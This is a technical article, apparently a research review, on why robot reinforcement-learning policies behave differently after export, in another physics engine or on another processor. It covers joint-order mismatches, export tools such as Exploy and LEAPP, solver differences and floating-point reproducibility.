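The reward formula explains nearly all of the drop. Among its terms are one for the torso's position and one for its orientation. Each is worth at most 5 points over a ten-second episode and shrinks as the error grows:

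points = 5 × exp(−error² / width²)

With a width of 0.3 metres for position, an error of 0.13 metres gives about 4.1 points and an error of 0.53 metres about 0.2, a loss of 3.9. For orientation, a width of 0.4 and errors of 0.076 and 0.236 radians give a loss of 1.3. The two losses total 5.2 points, close to the logged drop of 5.17. The calculation is approximate because it uses average errors, but it suggests that version 3 danced about as well as version 2, but in the wrong place.

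The size of the position error also suggests that the policy had learned to rely less on its position estimate. If it had relied on the estimate completely, an offset of 15 centimetres in each of the three directions would have put the robot about 26 centimetres from the correct place, but it ended up twice as far away.

On the real robot, version 3 danced on a hard floor for 22 seconds without a safety rope, the project's first sustained free-standing run. It failed in the one-legged sections. Version 2 had completed the whole routine twice, but only on a foam mat with people steadying it by hand. Shehata also saw version 3 follow a drifting position less than its parent policy had.

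The paper's abstract calls this a controlled comparison, which is too strong, because Shehata acknowledges elsewhere that the floor, operator and session were not matched between versions. The floor is a particular problem. The paper reports that foam made every version fall, so version 2 may have needed the steadying hands partly because of the mat. Corrupted gains are another possible cause, because Shehata reports checked or repaired files only from version 3 onward. There were also very few trials, with at least two logged for version 2 and at least one for version 3.

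Later versions don't settle the question. Shehata turned off the constant offsets to export the policy and didn't turn them back on, so versions 4 to 11 trained without them. They started from version 3's weights and may have kept some of its behaviour, but they also had easier choreography, with smaller leg movements and less travel across the floor. In simulation they went back to following the position estimate closely. Version 10 danced for 9.7 minutes without a rope and ended about 1.5 metres from its starting point, behind it, as expected of a policy that follows a drifting estimate. The same policy had drifted less three months earlier, and Shehata suspects a change in the robot's calibration. The obvious next experiment is to restore the offsets for a long dance.

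*ECO* offers some support for the general idea. Its policies were also trained with constant biases as well as noise, matched to hardware measurements, and they worked on the real robot. The paper lists this training method among several factors that mattered, so its separate contribution is unknown. The G1 study comes from one team working with one model of robot and one dance.

### Joint order and other mismatches in Isaac Sim

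The same kind of failure can occur without a real robot. Several users of NVIDIA's software have reported that policies they trained in Isaac Lab worked there but failed when they loaded them into Isaac Sim with their own scripts. None of the threads established a cause, but they are still useful because they include code or settings in which a mismatch could easily go unnoticed.

In *Custom Quadruped Policy Works in IsaacLab but Fails in IsaacSim*, a user's spider-like robot walked in Isaac Lab but only wiggled in Isaac Sim. The user had checked the stiffness and damping and tried several action scales. The posted script rebuilds the observation by hand from 41 numbers and reorders the joints using a list the user typed in. If that list doesn't match the order used in training, the reordering scrambles the joints. The script also doesn't normalize observations, which would matter if the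 training did. It loads the weights with an option that makes PyTorch ignore layers whose names don't match, so a misnamed layer would keep its random starting weights without raising an error.

The user in *RL Policy Deployment on Isaac Sim fails* had adapted NVIDIA's H1 example to a G1 and matched the observations to those in Isaac Lab, but the robot still failed. The posted settings multiply each output by 0.5 and order the outputs as hip yaw, hip roll, hip pitch, knee and ankles. The simulator may list the joints in a different order. A script that passed the outputs on without reordering them could then send the hip yaw command, which turns the leg, to the hip pitch joint, which swings it forward.

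A third user asked in *Issues deploying pretrained policies in Isaac Sim* how to find out how long the observation should be and which value belongs in each position. Isaac Lab assembles the observation automatically from a list of terms, but the deployment script has to build it with code written by the user. NVIDIA's reply directed the user to another forum.

Joint order can differ even between two NVIDIA simulators. According to NVIDIA's *Transferring Policies from Isaac Gym Preview Releases*, the older Isaac Gym lists joints one limb at a time, while Isaac Sim lists the joints nearest the body first and then moves outward. For a robot with five joints, Isaac Gym's order is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and Isaac Sim's is 1, 2, 4, 3, 5. In Isaac Sim, a policy trained in Isaac Gym would read joint 4's angle as joint 3's, and its commands for the two joints would also be swapped.

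Orientation can cause a similar error. Both programs describe it with four numbers called a quaternion, but Isaac Gym puts the number called w last and Isaac Sim puts it first. An upright robot facing forward is 1, 0, 0, 0 in Isaac Sim. A policy trained with Isaac Gym's order would receive those numbers as the orientation of an upside-down robot.

Wrong units can also corrupt the gains. NVIDIA notes that Isaac Sim's editing window takes stiffness per degree, whereas Isaac Gym uses stiffness per radian. One radian is about 57.3 degrees, so a stiffness of 99.1 per radian should be entered as 1.73. Entering 99.1 makes the joint 57 times too stiff. Angles must instead be multiplied by 57.3, and in NVIDIA's *Tutorial 13*, on preparing a legged robot for a walking policy, users do this by hand for every joint. The H1's default knee angle of 0.79 radians is 45 degrees, and entering 0.79 would leave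 the leg almost straight.

Matching joints by name instead of by position removes much of this risk. NVIDIA's guide *Sim-to-Sim Policy Transfer* explains how to move policies between two physics engines that may order joints differently. It uses a file that lists every joint name in both orders, and a script uses the names to reorder the observations and actions. The script is written for observations that list body measurements first and joint measurements after them, so a policy with a different layout still needs code changes.

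## Exporting the environment's code together with the network

Matching joints by name prevents one kind of mismatch, but someone still has to rewrite the rest of the observation and action code for the robot. In 2026 several robotics groups published tools that avoid most of this rewriting. Some of these tools put the code itself into the exported files, and others export a machine-readable description that a second program uses to rebuild the observations and commands.

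### Recording the environment's operations

Exploy, which Bellicoso and Wollschläger of the RAI Institute released in March 2026, writes the observation code, the network and the action code into a single ONNX file. It traces the training environment's functions by running them and recording every PyTorch operation they perform. Stable Baselines3's recipe traces only the policy. To use Exploy, the developer writes a thin adapter that identifies the functions that build observations and process actions, though ready-made adapters exist for Isaac Lab and another framework, MjLab.

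RAI Institute's *Exporter Tutorial* uses a toy environment whose state consists of three lists of numbers named foo, bar and baz. The ten numbers in the observation come from foo + 1, bar + 2 × baz, baz, and the previous action. At the start, the first entry of bar is 0.5 and the first entry of baz is −7, so the fifth number in the observation is 0.5 − 14 = −13.5. The environment also multiplies each action by 3 and adds 2, so a network output of 0.5 becomes a command of 3.5. After a network-only export, a programmer would have to repeat this arithmetic in the robot's software. With Exploy, the robot's software passes in foo, bar and baz and gets back the command of 3.5.

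The developer has to declare the file's inputs, outputs and memory. Inputs are values that the robot supplies, and outputs are values that it reads back, such as the command. Memory consists of values that must be passed to the file again at the next step, such as the previous action. Each memory value is both an input and an output, and the runtime copies the output back to the input between steps.

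The file contains two paths because a simulation usually runs faster than its policy. At a decimation of 4, each action lasts for four physics steps. One path builds the observation and runs the network at the policy's rate, and the other processes the action at the simulation's rate. The difference matters if the action code changes something at every physics step, such as moving a joint's target half the remaining distance to its new value. After four steps the target has covered 94% of the distance, but it would cover only 50% if the runtime ran this code once per action.

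LEAPP, an NVIDIA tool, also traces code as it runs. The developer marks where data enters and leaves each stage, and LEAPP exports every stage as a separate model, along with a text file describing how the stages connect. NVIDIA's *LEAPP* lists normalization, recurrent state, unit conversion and clipping among the steps it can capture. Isaac Lab has an export script that adds the marks automatically, so users don't have to change their training code. According to Isaac Lab's *Exporting Policies with LEAPP*, the script can't trace calculations in NumPy, a common Python library for arrays, and doesn't support code that chooses between branches according to a traced value. Developers would therefore have to rewrite an observation function that behaves differently when the robot is tipping over before exporting it.

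### Inputs that drop out of the file

Tracing can itself fail silently by leaving out an input. Exploy includes an input only if the observation code reads the exact tensor (PyTorch's name for an array of numbers) that the developer registered, not another tensor with equal values.

Suppose a policy observes velocity relative to the robot's body, but the simulator provides only velocity relative to the world. The developer registers an input with a function that rotates the world velocity into the body's frame. Each call to this function creates a new tensor. When the observation code performs the same rotation during tracing, it creates a separate tensor, so the registered input isn't connected to the traced computation and the exporter leaves it out. The RAI Institute describes such an input as "silently dropped", although the exporter prints a message afterwards listing any omitted inputs.

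The result depends on whether the developer also registered the world velocity and the body's orientation as inputs. If so, the file performs the rotation and the robot has to supply both. If not, tracing would normally store their values at export as constants. If the robot was standing still at export, the policy would then receive a velocity of zero however fast the robot moved.

Exploy addresses this with an object called DerivedTensor, which calculates the quantity once before tracing and makes the observation code read the stored result. The input then stays in the file, but the robot has to supply the body-frame velocity, so a programmer must again write the rotation separately for the robot.

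Developers can easily forget to register an input. The tutorial's first listing registers foo but not bar or baz, which appear only in the complete version further down. A file exported from the first listing would presumably contain bar and baz as constants, so the fifth number in the observation would stay at −13.5 instead of rising by 3.2 with every decision, as it does in the original environment.

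LEAPP has the same weakness. According to NVIDIA's *Runtime and validation*, it treats any variable input that the developer missed as a constant. Even the automatic marks can be in the wrong place. Isaac Lab's *Extensions Changelog* records a June 2026 correction to how the direction of gravity is exported. The exported file now takes the body's orientation as its input and calculates that direction itself.

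### Comparing the exported file with the original

Exploy's `evaluate` function would expose the frozen bar and baz after one step. It runs the original environment and the exported file side by side and compares their observations, actions and outputs at every step. RAI Institute's *Core Exporter Functionality* gives default absolute and relative tolerances of 0.00001 each. By the usual rule, the permitted difference is

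absolute tolerance + relative tolerance × size of the value

For the H1's knee target of 0.89 radians, this permits an error of about 0.00002 radians, which is 0.004 newton-metres of torque at a stiffness of 200. The test is far stronger than Stable Baselines3's check with a single all-zero observation, because it covers many states and the whole calculation from robot state to command.

The check is still less demanding than real use. At every step, the exported file receives its inputs from the original environment's state, so a small error in one action can't make the two programs diverge. By default, the check also takes the memory values from the environment for 50 steps before using the exported file's own memory, which avoids a build-up of numerical error, according to the documentation. The tutorial's test lasts at most 20 steps, so it ends before the switch. On a robot, the file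 depends on its own earlier outputs from the second step onward.

The tutorial also tests a copy of the file that ONNX Runtime has already optimized, but recommends deploying the unoptimized file. By default, ONNX Runtime on the robot optimizes that file when loading it. If the developer and the robot have different versions of ONNX Runtime, the network may be optimized differently on each, and the test covers only the developer's version.

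Isaac Lab's LEAPP script records a short rollout, five steps by default, and then replays the recorded inputs through the exported models. Its default relative tolerance is 0.001, a hundred times looser than Exploy's. At that tolerance, the knee target could be off by 0.0009 radians, which would change the torque by 0.18 newton-metres, still a small error for this joint.

The short rollout is a bigger limitation, because at 50 decisions a second, five steps last only a tenth of a second. If the operator's command doesn't change in that time, a file that has stored the command as a constant will still pass. NVIDIA advises developers to trace representative runs rather than just one trivial example. LEAPP also counts a stage that has no compiled model to test as successful.

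Isaac Lab's LeappDeploymentEnv program tests the exported policy in closed loop by running it in simulation without the training code. Errors can accumulate there as they would on a robot.

### A written description and a second simulator

AGILE, NVIDIA's workflow for training humanoids, exports the network with a description of its interface, which lists the joint names, the order of the observations, the past observations to keep and the scaling of the actions (Zhao, Cathomen and colleagues, *AGILE*, 2026). A person can read this description more easily than a traced graph, but the program that reads it needs its own code for every kind of observation. For example, if the description includes the direction of gravity, the program has to calculate it with the same sign and in the same frame as Isaac Lab did.

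AGILE tests the result in MuJoCo. A program reads the description, assembles the observations and runs the policy through a script of commands, such as a sweep of forward speeds. The user supplies the MuJoCo model of the robot. Because the simulator and robot model are different, the test can reveal joint-order mistakes that a replay in the original program would reproduce unnoticed.

The fixed script makes it easier to compare one release with the next. For a G1 policy that controls walking speed and body height, the error in forward speed was 0.070 metres per second over a 50-second script. Under random commands, the error averaged 0.142 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.019. A faulty change that raised the error by 0.01 could go unnoticed amid that variation. Zhao and colleagues had to lengthen the random runs to 500 seconds to reduce the standard deviation to 0.003. They report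 these errors only for MuJoCo, so the figures do not measure how much performance the policy lost when it moved from Isaac Lab.

The MuJoCo test also catches bad policies that have been exported correctly. Policies that consistently violated joint limits in Isaac Lab reliably failed in MuJoCo, and the developers used this feedback to fine-tune them before trying again.

If the robot is unstable in MuJoCo, NVIDIA's *Sim-to-MuJoCo Transfer* suggests reducing the PD gains to 0.3 times their values, which would lower a stiffness of 200 to 60. This may keep the robot upright, but if a wrong gain caused the instability, the change hides the fault that the MuJoCo test was meant to find.

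### Testing with the robot's own software

A test in a second simulator is more informative if it runs the software that will later control the robot. *ZEST* (Sleiman, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a pipeline at the RAI Institute and Boston Dynamics. The team used it to deploy acrobatic policies on the G1, Spot and Boston Dynamics' full-size humanoid, Atlas.

During training, the pipeline exports policies to ONNX and stores them in a registry with metadata that records all the relevant settings. An evaluation simulator that mirrors the robot's software stack retrieves a policy and uses the metadata to configure its controller. Once the policy performs well there, the same automated process installs it on the robot, so nobody has to copy gains or joint orders by hand between the simulator and the robot.

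The design of the policies also removes some possible sources of error. They use only direct readings from onboard sensors, so they need no state estimator, and the developers use the same PD gains in simulation and on hardware.

Exploy offers a similar arrangement through a C++ controller that can run on hardware, in a simulator or in a unit test. RAI Institute's *Controller Tutorial* shows what the developer still has to write: functions that read each sensor, send a target to each motor and obtain commands, for instance from a joystick. The controller stops with an error at start-up if a required sensor function is missing, but it starts normally if a programmer connects the left knee's name to the right knee's sensor. It reads the policy's update rate from the file, so nobody has to enter it by hand and risk getting it wrong.

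Unusual policies need more hand-written code. RAI Institute's *Isaac Lab Framework* documents automatic support for one type of velocity command, one type of distance sensor and actions that control joints.

| System | What travels with the network | What people still write | Test before the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploy | Traced observation and action code, memory, update rate, gains | Sensor, motor and command functions | Side-by-side run with the original environment |
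| LEAPP | Traced code in stages, connections between them, starting values for memory | Links to the robot's sensors and motors | Replay of a short rollout; optional run in simulation |
| AGILE | Description of joints, observations, history and action scaling | Code for each kind of observation, hardware drivers | Scripted runs in MuJoCo |
| ZEST | Metadata with all relevant settings | Controller software that applies the settings | Runs in a simulator that mirrors the robot's software |

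### Whether the policy behaves identically

According to the exporter tutorial, Exploy "ensures the exported model behaves identically in simulation and on hardware". On the project's main page, Bellicoso and Wollschläger write more cautiously of maximizing confidence that it will.

A successful side-by-side run shows only that, in the states the test visited, the exported file turned the same inputs into the same commands, within a tolerance. This rules out most of the omissions that affect network-only exports. But a run on level ground without stumbles provides little evidence about the commands the robot will receive during a fall.

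The comparison also takes its inputs from the simulator, so it can't reveal a miswired sensor, a biased velocity estimate or a mistake in the robot's version of a derived input. Exploy lets developers keep a camera-processing network outside the exported policy and run it as a separate program on the robot. During the check, the original Python version of that network supplies the input, so the robot's version isn't tested.

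Timing can differ too. Exploy's controller has an asynchronous mode that calculates actions in the background and sends each one at the start of the next cycle. At 50 cycles a second, each command arrives 20 milliseconds after the measurements it is based on. If the calculation takes too long, the controller skips a cycle and still reports success. Comparing outputs won't reveal these skips, but developers can find them by monitoring the recorded calculation times.

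The exported file does not include the simulator's physics. Zhao and colleagues traced their main failures during development to inaccurate models of motors and contact, and to policies whose movements were too aggressive for real motors. They addressed these failures by changing the training. Sleiman and colleagues found that an existing model of Spot was good enough for most movements, but for a triple backflip they had to add the robot's power limits and motor losses to the simulation.

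Finally, an exporter reproduces settings that were already wrong. Exploy's Isaac Lab adapter stores the motor gains as metadata, as the dancing G1's file did. Like other comparisons of outputs, the side-by-side check would miss a corrupted gain. It would also miss a joint that turns the wrong way in the training simulator's model of the robot, because the original and exported code would use the same wrong direction.

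AGILE addresses some of these errors before training begins. Developers move each joint with a slider and can watch a mirrored robot beside the original, which makes a reversed axis easy to spot. They also send a zero action and check that the robot stands stably, which catches wrong default poses. Both checks require someone who knows how the robot should move.

### Whether failures have become rarer

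None of these groups has published a count of deployment failures before and after adopting its tool. Sleiman and colleagues state that their automated process guarantees consistency and eliminates manual setup errors. Their policies succeeded consistently in repeated hardware trials, but either good training or good deployment software could explain that.

Zhao and colleagues come closer to a controlled test. They compared results with and without each of five training techniques, but they made no such comparison for the interface descriptions. All five of their tasks worked on real robots. The researchers judged this by whether the robot remained stable and completed the task, because they had no motion-capture system to measure its movements.

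Testing these checks directly would take little effort. Researchers could plant known faults in working exports, such as two swapped joints, a missing normalization step or a stiffness that is 20% too low, and count how many each check detects. Exploy's comparison should catch the swapped joints and the missing normalization but miss the wrong stiffness.

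## The same policy in a different physics engine

A correctly exported policy produces the same commands, but the physics engine can still compute their effects differently. In the NVIDIA forum post *Completely different results when evaluating on CPU vs GPU*, vassil17 described a four-legged robot that had learned to jump in place in Isaac Gym. When PhysX, NVIDIA's physics engine, ran on the GPU instead of the CPU, the robot jumped "almost a metre higher" under the same policy, and the contact forces nearly doubled.

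This is one user's observation, and the heights posted in the same thread show a smaller gap. Those heights also vary with the solver (the routine that calculates contact forces) and with how the program represents the ground.

| Solver and ground | Jump height on CPU (m) | Jump height on GPU (m) |
|---|---|---|
| TGS, flat plane | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| TGS, triangle mesh | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| PGS, flat plane | 0.71 | 0.92 |
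| PGS, triangle mesh | 0.71 | 0.59 |

The largest gap is 41 centimetres. Height grows with the square of take-off speed, so a 30% faster take-off would explain the gap if the user measured height from take-off.

Two other users in the thread also found simulation on the GPU less realistic, and one of them could not get friction below a certain level on it. Isaac Lab has since succeeded Isaac Gym, and *Isaac Lab* (2025) describes many improvements to the physics engine, so the heights may not apply to NVIDIA's current software.

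### How an engine calculates contact

A physics engine has to find forces that keep feet out of the floor, hold joints together and resist sliding. Satisfying one of these constraints can violate another, so PhysX works through them repeatedly. According to the *Simulation* chapter of NVIDIA's PhysX manual, more iterations give more accurate results, and the default is four main iterations per step.

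The number of iterations matters, for example, when two equal boxes are stacked on a floor and gravity has just given each a downward speed of 1. A simple solver first stops the lower box at the floor. The upper box is still moving into it, so the solver then evens out their speeds, and both end the first iteration sinking at 0.5. Their speed falls to 0.25 after the second iteration, 0.06 after the fourth and 0.004 after the eighth. The order in which the solver handles the contacts also matters. If it handled the contact between the boxes before the one with the floor, four iterations would leave the lower box still and the upper one sinking at 0.125. Software updates can change this order, as version 3.8.1 of MuJoCo did for one of its solvers in May 2026.

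PhysX has two solvers. PGS runs all its iterations, then moves the bodies once. TGS divides the step into as many substeps as there are iterations and moves the bodies after each. With vassil17's settings (a step of 0.005 seconds and four iterations), TGS moves the robot every 0.00125 seconds. TGS also recalculates friction in every iteration, whereas PGS by default does so only in the last three.

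The length of the simulation time step affects impacts. A foot descending at 2 metres per second travels 10 millimetres in a 0.005-second step but only 4 millimetres in a 0.002-second step. If the foot ends a time step inside the floor, the solver pushes it out with a force that a real floor would not apply.

The type of ground matters because an engine uses different routines to detect a foot's contact with a plane and with a triangle mesh, so the solver may receive different contact points. NVIDIA's *GPU Rigid Bodies* says that GPU mode also enables separate GPU code for finding contacts and solving constraints. In vassil17's tests, the type of ground made no difference on the CPU but changed the height by 20 to 33 centimetres on the GPU.

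An NVIDIA developer asked whether more solver iterations would help. With eight iterations, the CPU and GPU heights roughly agreed. The GPU height had fallen by only one or two centimetres, so the CPU height must have risen. A time step of 0.002 seconds also brought the two heights together. These results suggest that much of the gap came from stopping the solver early, although nobody in the thread traced it to specific code.

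### Learning an engine's errors

Training can reinforce behaviour that exploits the engine's errors. If a solver computes too large a force when a foot strikes the ground, a jumping policy can learn to time its leg movements to use the extra force. In an engine without the error, the same movements produce a lower jump. It is unclear whether this happened to vassil17's robot, because vassil17 doesn't mention in the post which processor the training used.

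Errors can also enter through the observations. NVIDIA's manual gives the example of a body on a vertical sliding joint, which a motor holds up like a spring. Once the body has settled, its velocity should read zero. By default, however, TGS applies a whole step's worth of gravity at the start and the spring force in small portions afterwards. The body therefore dips and rises within every step. It ends each step where it began, but it is moving upward at that moment, and the engine reports that speed. For a soft spring and n iterations, the manual's example code implies a reading of about

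gravity × step × (n − 1) / 2n

With four iterations and a step of 0.005 seconds, the error is 9.81 × 0.005 × 3/8 = 0.018 metres per second. A policy trained on such readings learns to treat 0.018 as standing still, but another engine would give it 0 in the same situation. The error is small, and PhysX has a setting that removes it by applying gravity in portions as well.

### Identical robots in different places

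Isaac Gym simulates thousands of robots side by side in one scene, so a robot's coordinates depend on its place in the grid. In *Different results based on environment spacing*, aart.stuurman ran the same simulation at two places and got different results. With wide spacing, some robots drifted across flat ground without any motor commands, and the drift changed with their position in the grid. Setting the spacing to zero removed the differences.

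NVIDIA's reply attributed the differences to the gaps between float32 numbers, which widen as the numbers get larger. The gap between neighbouring positions is 0.00006 millimetres at half a metre from the origin and 0.008 millimetres at 100 metres. Such distances are realistic, since a grid of 64 by 64 robots spaced 3 metres apart is 189 metres wide. A foot sliding at half a millimetre per second moves 0.0025 millimetres per step. Near the origin, the simulated position changes accordingly. At 100 metres, the movement is less than half a gap, so rounding cancels it at every step and the foot never moves.

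NVIDIA considers such deviations harmless in training because the robots normally do different things anyway, but it did not expect robots to drift when there is friction. Separate CPU simulations were the better choice for aart.stuurman, who needed exactly repeatable evaluations.

### What NVIDIA guarantees

According to *Reproducibility and Determinism*, a page in NVIDIA's Isaac Lab documentation, simulations of rigid bodies and jointed robots give identical results on the same hardware with the same version of Isaac Sim. On different hardware, rounding can change the results. NVIDIA does not guarantee identical results for scenes with cloth or soft bodies, even on the same machine.

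According to the PhysX manual, the guarantee for rigid bodies holds only if the same objects are added in the same order and simulated with the same time steps. Adding an object can change how the others move even if it never touches them, so a policy may behave slightly differently alone than among 4,000 copies of itself. Resuming from a state saved during contact can also break repeatability, as NVIDIA's *Known Physics Limitations* explains, because PhysX can't save all its internal contact data. In Isaac Lab, it is better to randomize friction before the simulation starts, because changing it during a GPU run can alter the order of calculations and cause other simulation problems.

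In the thread *"Rewards" in repetitive tests are clearly different*, Isaac Gym user DDPG7 describes testing one trained robot-arm policy repeatedly. On the CPU setting, every episode after the first scored exactly 173,245,376 points. On the GPU setting, the scores varied far more than rounding would suggest, with totals of roughly 170, 344, 886 and 925 million. NVIDIA's staff suggested possible causes, including randomization during the run, but the thread ends without a diagnosis.

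### Game engines and the speed of the clock

Game engines add another source of variation, because developers often speed up the game's clock to train faster. Unity advances its physics every 0.02 seconds of game time by default, but runs some of the developer's code once per displayed frame. At normal speed and 60 frames a second, a frame covers 0.017 seconds of game time, so this code runs about as often as the physics. At 20 times normal speed, a frame covers 0.33 seconds, so the code runs once every 17 or so physics steps.

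Suppose a developer puts the code that pushes the agent in the per-frame function. During training, the agent receives one push every 17 physics steps, but in the finished game it receives about one per step. A policy that learned to steer with rare pushes may then overshoot constantly, although its weights and the physics step are unchanged. Testing the policy at normal speed before release would reveal the problem, and moving the code to the function that runs at each physics step would fix it.

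Unity doesn't guarantee repeatable physics even at a constant speed. It closed the bug report *PhysX simulation is not consistent on the same platform with the same input* as "Won't Fix".

### New versions of the standard MuJoCo tasks

Researchers compare algorithms on a set of simulated robot tasks that run in MuJoCo. The Farama Foundation maintains these tasks in Gymnasium and numbers each revision, and its *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* describes the latest. Some revisions change the physics. Until version 5, the two-legged Walker2d had a friction of 1.9 on its left foot and 0.9 on its right, so a policy could learn a limp that suited the mismatch.

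Other revisions change the score for the same movement. A bug in version 4 of the Humanoid task set the penalty for hard contacts to zero, and version 5 restores it. At the default weight, contact forces whose squares add up to a million lower the score by 0.5 points per step, or 500 over a full episode of 1,000 steps. Staying upright for a full episode adds 5,000. In version 5, the robot also no longer gets the 5-point reward for staying upright on steps when it has fallen. By default the episode ends when the robot falls, so a fall lowers the score by only 5 points more than before, yet Farama reports faster learning.

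A mismatch is easiest to notice when the number of inputs changes. Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* explains that version 5 removed inputs that were always zero. Without those 28 inputs, a version 4 policy receives 348 numbers instead of 376 and stops with an error. An older fault caused no error. *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (2020) warns that Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, wrongly set contact-force inputs to zero when used with MuJoCo 2.0. A policy trained with an earlier MuJoCo would have received the right number of inputs, but they would have contained no information about contact.

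The task's version number doesn't fully identify the physics, because the same task can run on different versions of MuJoCo. In *Problems with Collisions in Pusher-v4*, a user reloaded a policy trained in MuJoCo 2.3.7 to push an object with a robot arm. Collisions stopped working from version 3.0.0 onward. MuJoCo's developers attributed the fault to the task's model file, which gave the object's main cylinder a mass of about eight millionths of a gram. Farama's maintainers tested heavier objects and proposed blocking Pusher-v4 on newer versions of MuJoCo.

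Such changes may be rare. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael, 2026) found no evidence that the dynamics had changed between releases in 350 pairs across eleven environments. It tested whether recorded movements obeyed equations that must always hold, such as those that fix the length of an arm segment. But its only MuJoCo tasks were a reaching arm and two pendulums, which involve little or no contact, so the tests could not have caught the Pusher fault.

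*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021) notes that many publications don't state which version of a task they used. This makes their scores hard to compare.

### The same policies in several engines

In *PolySim*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how much changing the physics engine matters for a humanoid. They trained G1 policies to imitate 14 recorded motions in Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim or the open-source simulator Genesis, then tested them without retraining in all three and in MuJoCo. An attempt failed if the average position error of the robot's body parts ever exceeded half a metre. The table gives the success rates.

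| Trained in | Tested in Isaac Gym | Tested in Isaac Sim | Tested in Genesis | Tested in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | 100% | 32% | 23% | 50% |
| Isaac Sim | 14% | 96% | 60% | 4% |
| Genesis | 4% | 72% | 100% | 12% |

Every policy performed best in the simulator it was trained in. The most surprising results came from moving policies between Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim, which evidently can behave differently even though both use PhysX.

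Jia, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *UniLab*, found much smaller losses. For each of four tasks, they tested two G1 policies, one trained in a version of MuJoCo and one in another engine, MotrixSim, and ran each for 100 episodes in both engines. The policies completed every episode of walking, dancing and flipping off a wall in both engines. In a shuttle run, success fell from 100% to 92% in one direction and from 97% to 91% in the other, though chance could explain the second drop. Policies can lose accuracy even when they complete every episode. In the wall flip, the average joint position error rose from 4.3 to 6.2 centimetres when the MuJoCo policy moved to MotrixSim.

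The two studies can't be compared directly because they used different engines, motions and definitions of success. Jia and colleagues counted any episode that did not end early as a success. Their training system also supports randomized physical properties for these robots, whereas Lei and colleagues left such randomization out of their main comparison. Separating these explanations would require training one set of policies with and without randomization and running them in all five simulators.

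### Matching, randomizing and mixing engines

Matching the solver settings is the easiest remedy because it needs no retraining, but the same settings can produce different behaviour in another engine. *SKooP* (2026) moved policies for a legged robot from Isaac Gym to MuJoCo. Isaac Gym sets rotor inertia, the resistance of a motor's spinning parts to changes in speed, to zero by default. That value caused failure in MuJoCo, so the tests there used 0.005. Even then, the robot followed turning commands less accurately than in Isaac Gym. Sometimes developers also have to alter the scene. To move a mug-grasping policy from PhysX to Newton, another engine, *Pose-Agnostic Robotic Functional Grasping via Observation-Action Canonicalization* (2026) replaced the shapes of the finger pads and mug handle with simpler ones to keep the contact stable. The policy still grasped well, but the test gives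 less evidence of how it would perform in Newton with the original shapes.

Developers can also test whether a policy depends on the solver without switching engines, by doubling the iterations or shortening the time step, as vassil17 did. If the behaviour changes a lot, the policy probably relies on an unfinished calculation. The test takes more computing time, since cutting the step from 0.005 to 0.002 seconds requires two and a half times as many steps.

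Domain randomization doesn't change how the engine calculates contact. Lei and colleagues argue that this limits how much it can help, and they propose training one policy in several engines at once. Training in Isaac Sim, Genesis and Isaac Gym together raised success in MuJoCo to 56%, compared with 4% for Isaac Sim alone, 12% for Genesis alone and 50% for Isaac Gym alone. The paper's headline gain of 52.8 percentage points is measured against Isaac Sim, the weakest baseline, and the gain over Isaac Gym, the strongest, is 6.4 points.

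The direct comparison with domain randomization covers a single motion. Policies trained with randomization in Isaac Gym or Isaac Sim succeeded in 10% of MuJoCo trials, while the policy trained in three engines succeeded in every trial. A policy trained in both Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim also succeeded in only 10%, so adding an engine does not always help. Training in the engines one after another also worked poorly, because the policy partly lost what it had learned in the earlier ones.

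A training iteration takes 5.0 seconds with three engines, 4.7 with Genesis alone and 2.1 with Isaac Gym alone. Lei and colleagues call the increase over Genesis negligible, but a team that now uses only Isaac Gym would train for more than twice as long. It would also have to maintain software that gives every engine the same joint order, units and gains, which could introduce the errors described in earlier sections.

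### Agreement between simulators and agreement with reality

Two physics engines can agree with each other and still not match reality. When vassil17 ran the jumping policy on a real robot, it reached slightly more than 0.50 metres, close to the original CPU result of 0.59. The settings that made the CPU and GPU agree had moved the CPU result away from this height, towards the GPU's 1 metre. The more careful calculation therefore gave a less realistic height, at least for this robot. As vassil17 recognized, the simulation may have left out something else that weakens a real jump, such as a motor limit. In that case, the early-stopped solver gave a realistic height only because its error offset that omission.

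Simulators often share such omissions, so a policy can pass in two of them and still fail on hardware. A policy that fails in MuJoCo might also still work on the robot, if MuJoCo is the less accurate simulator for that movement.

Lei and colleagues argue mathematically that a mixture of engines comes closer to reality than any single one. They assume that some blend of the engines' physics is closer to the real world than each engine is by itself, and their proof uses the best possible blend. The assumption can fail if all the engines err in the same direction, and the blend used in training may not be the best one. Their policies worked on a real G1, but they didn't test a policy trained in a single engine there, so the trial can't show that mixing engines helped.

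A second simulator is better evidence when someone has compared it with the robot. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) validated its MuJoCo model against hardware and adjusted it extensively using measurements, after which policies trained in it transferred reliably to the robot. Rather than simply run its Isaac Lab policy in that model, the paper trained a new policy in MuJoCo to imitate the movements learned in Isaac Lab, and deployed the new policy.

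## The same network on a different processor

A policy can output different commands on a different processor, even when the weights, inputs and program stay the same. In the PyTorch forum thread *Reproducibility and floating point arithmetics with(out) AVX512*, a user reports running one small network on two computers. The network has 100 inputs, a layer of 100 units and a single output, which the user named the action. One computer returned 0.48046374 and the other 0.48046288.

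The difference is about 8.6 × 10⁻⁷, or 29 times the gap between neighbouring float32 numbers of that size. An error this small is negligible in a single motor command. It matters only if the closed loop makes it grow, which depends more on the policy and the task than on the processor.

### Where the difference comes from

The first computer's processor supports AVX-512, a set of instructions that can process 16 float32 numbers at once. The older AVX2 instructions process eight. To add 100 products, a program might keep eight running subtotals with AVX2 or 16 with AVX-512, and combine them at the end. The numbers are then added in a different order, which changes the rounding.

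The user restricted PyTorch to AVX2, but the results matched only in a virtual machine with AVX-512 switched off. Nobody in the thread established why. Perhaps PyTorch's setting controls only its own kernels, and not the instructions used by a separate mathematics library. Intel's library, oneMKL, has its own AVX2 setting, which according to Intel's *Developer Guide* gives the same results on every Intel processor with AVX2 if the number of threads is fixed. For GPUs, Intel guarantees identical results only between devices with the same product name.

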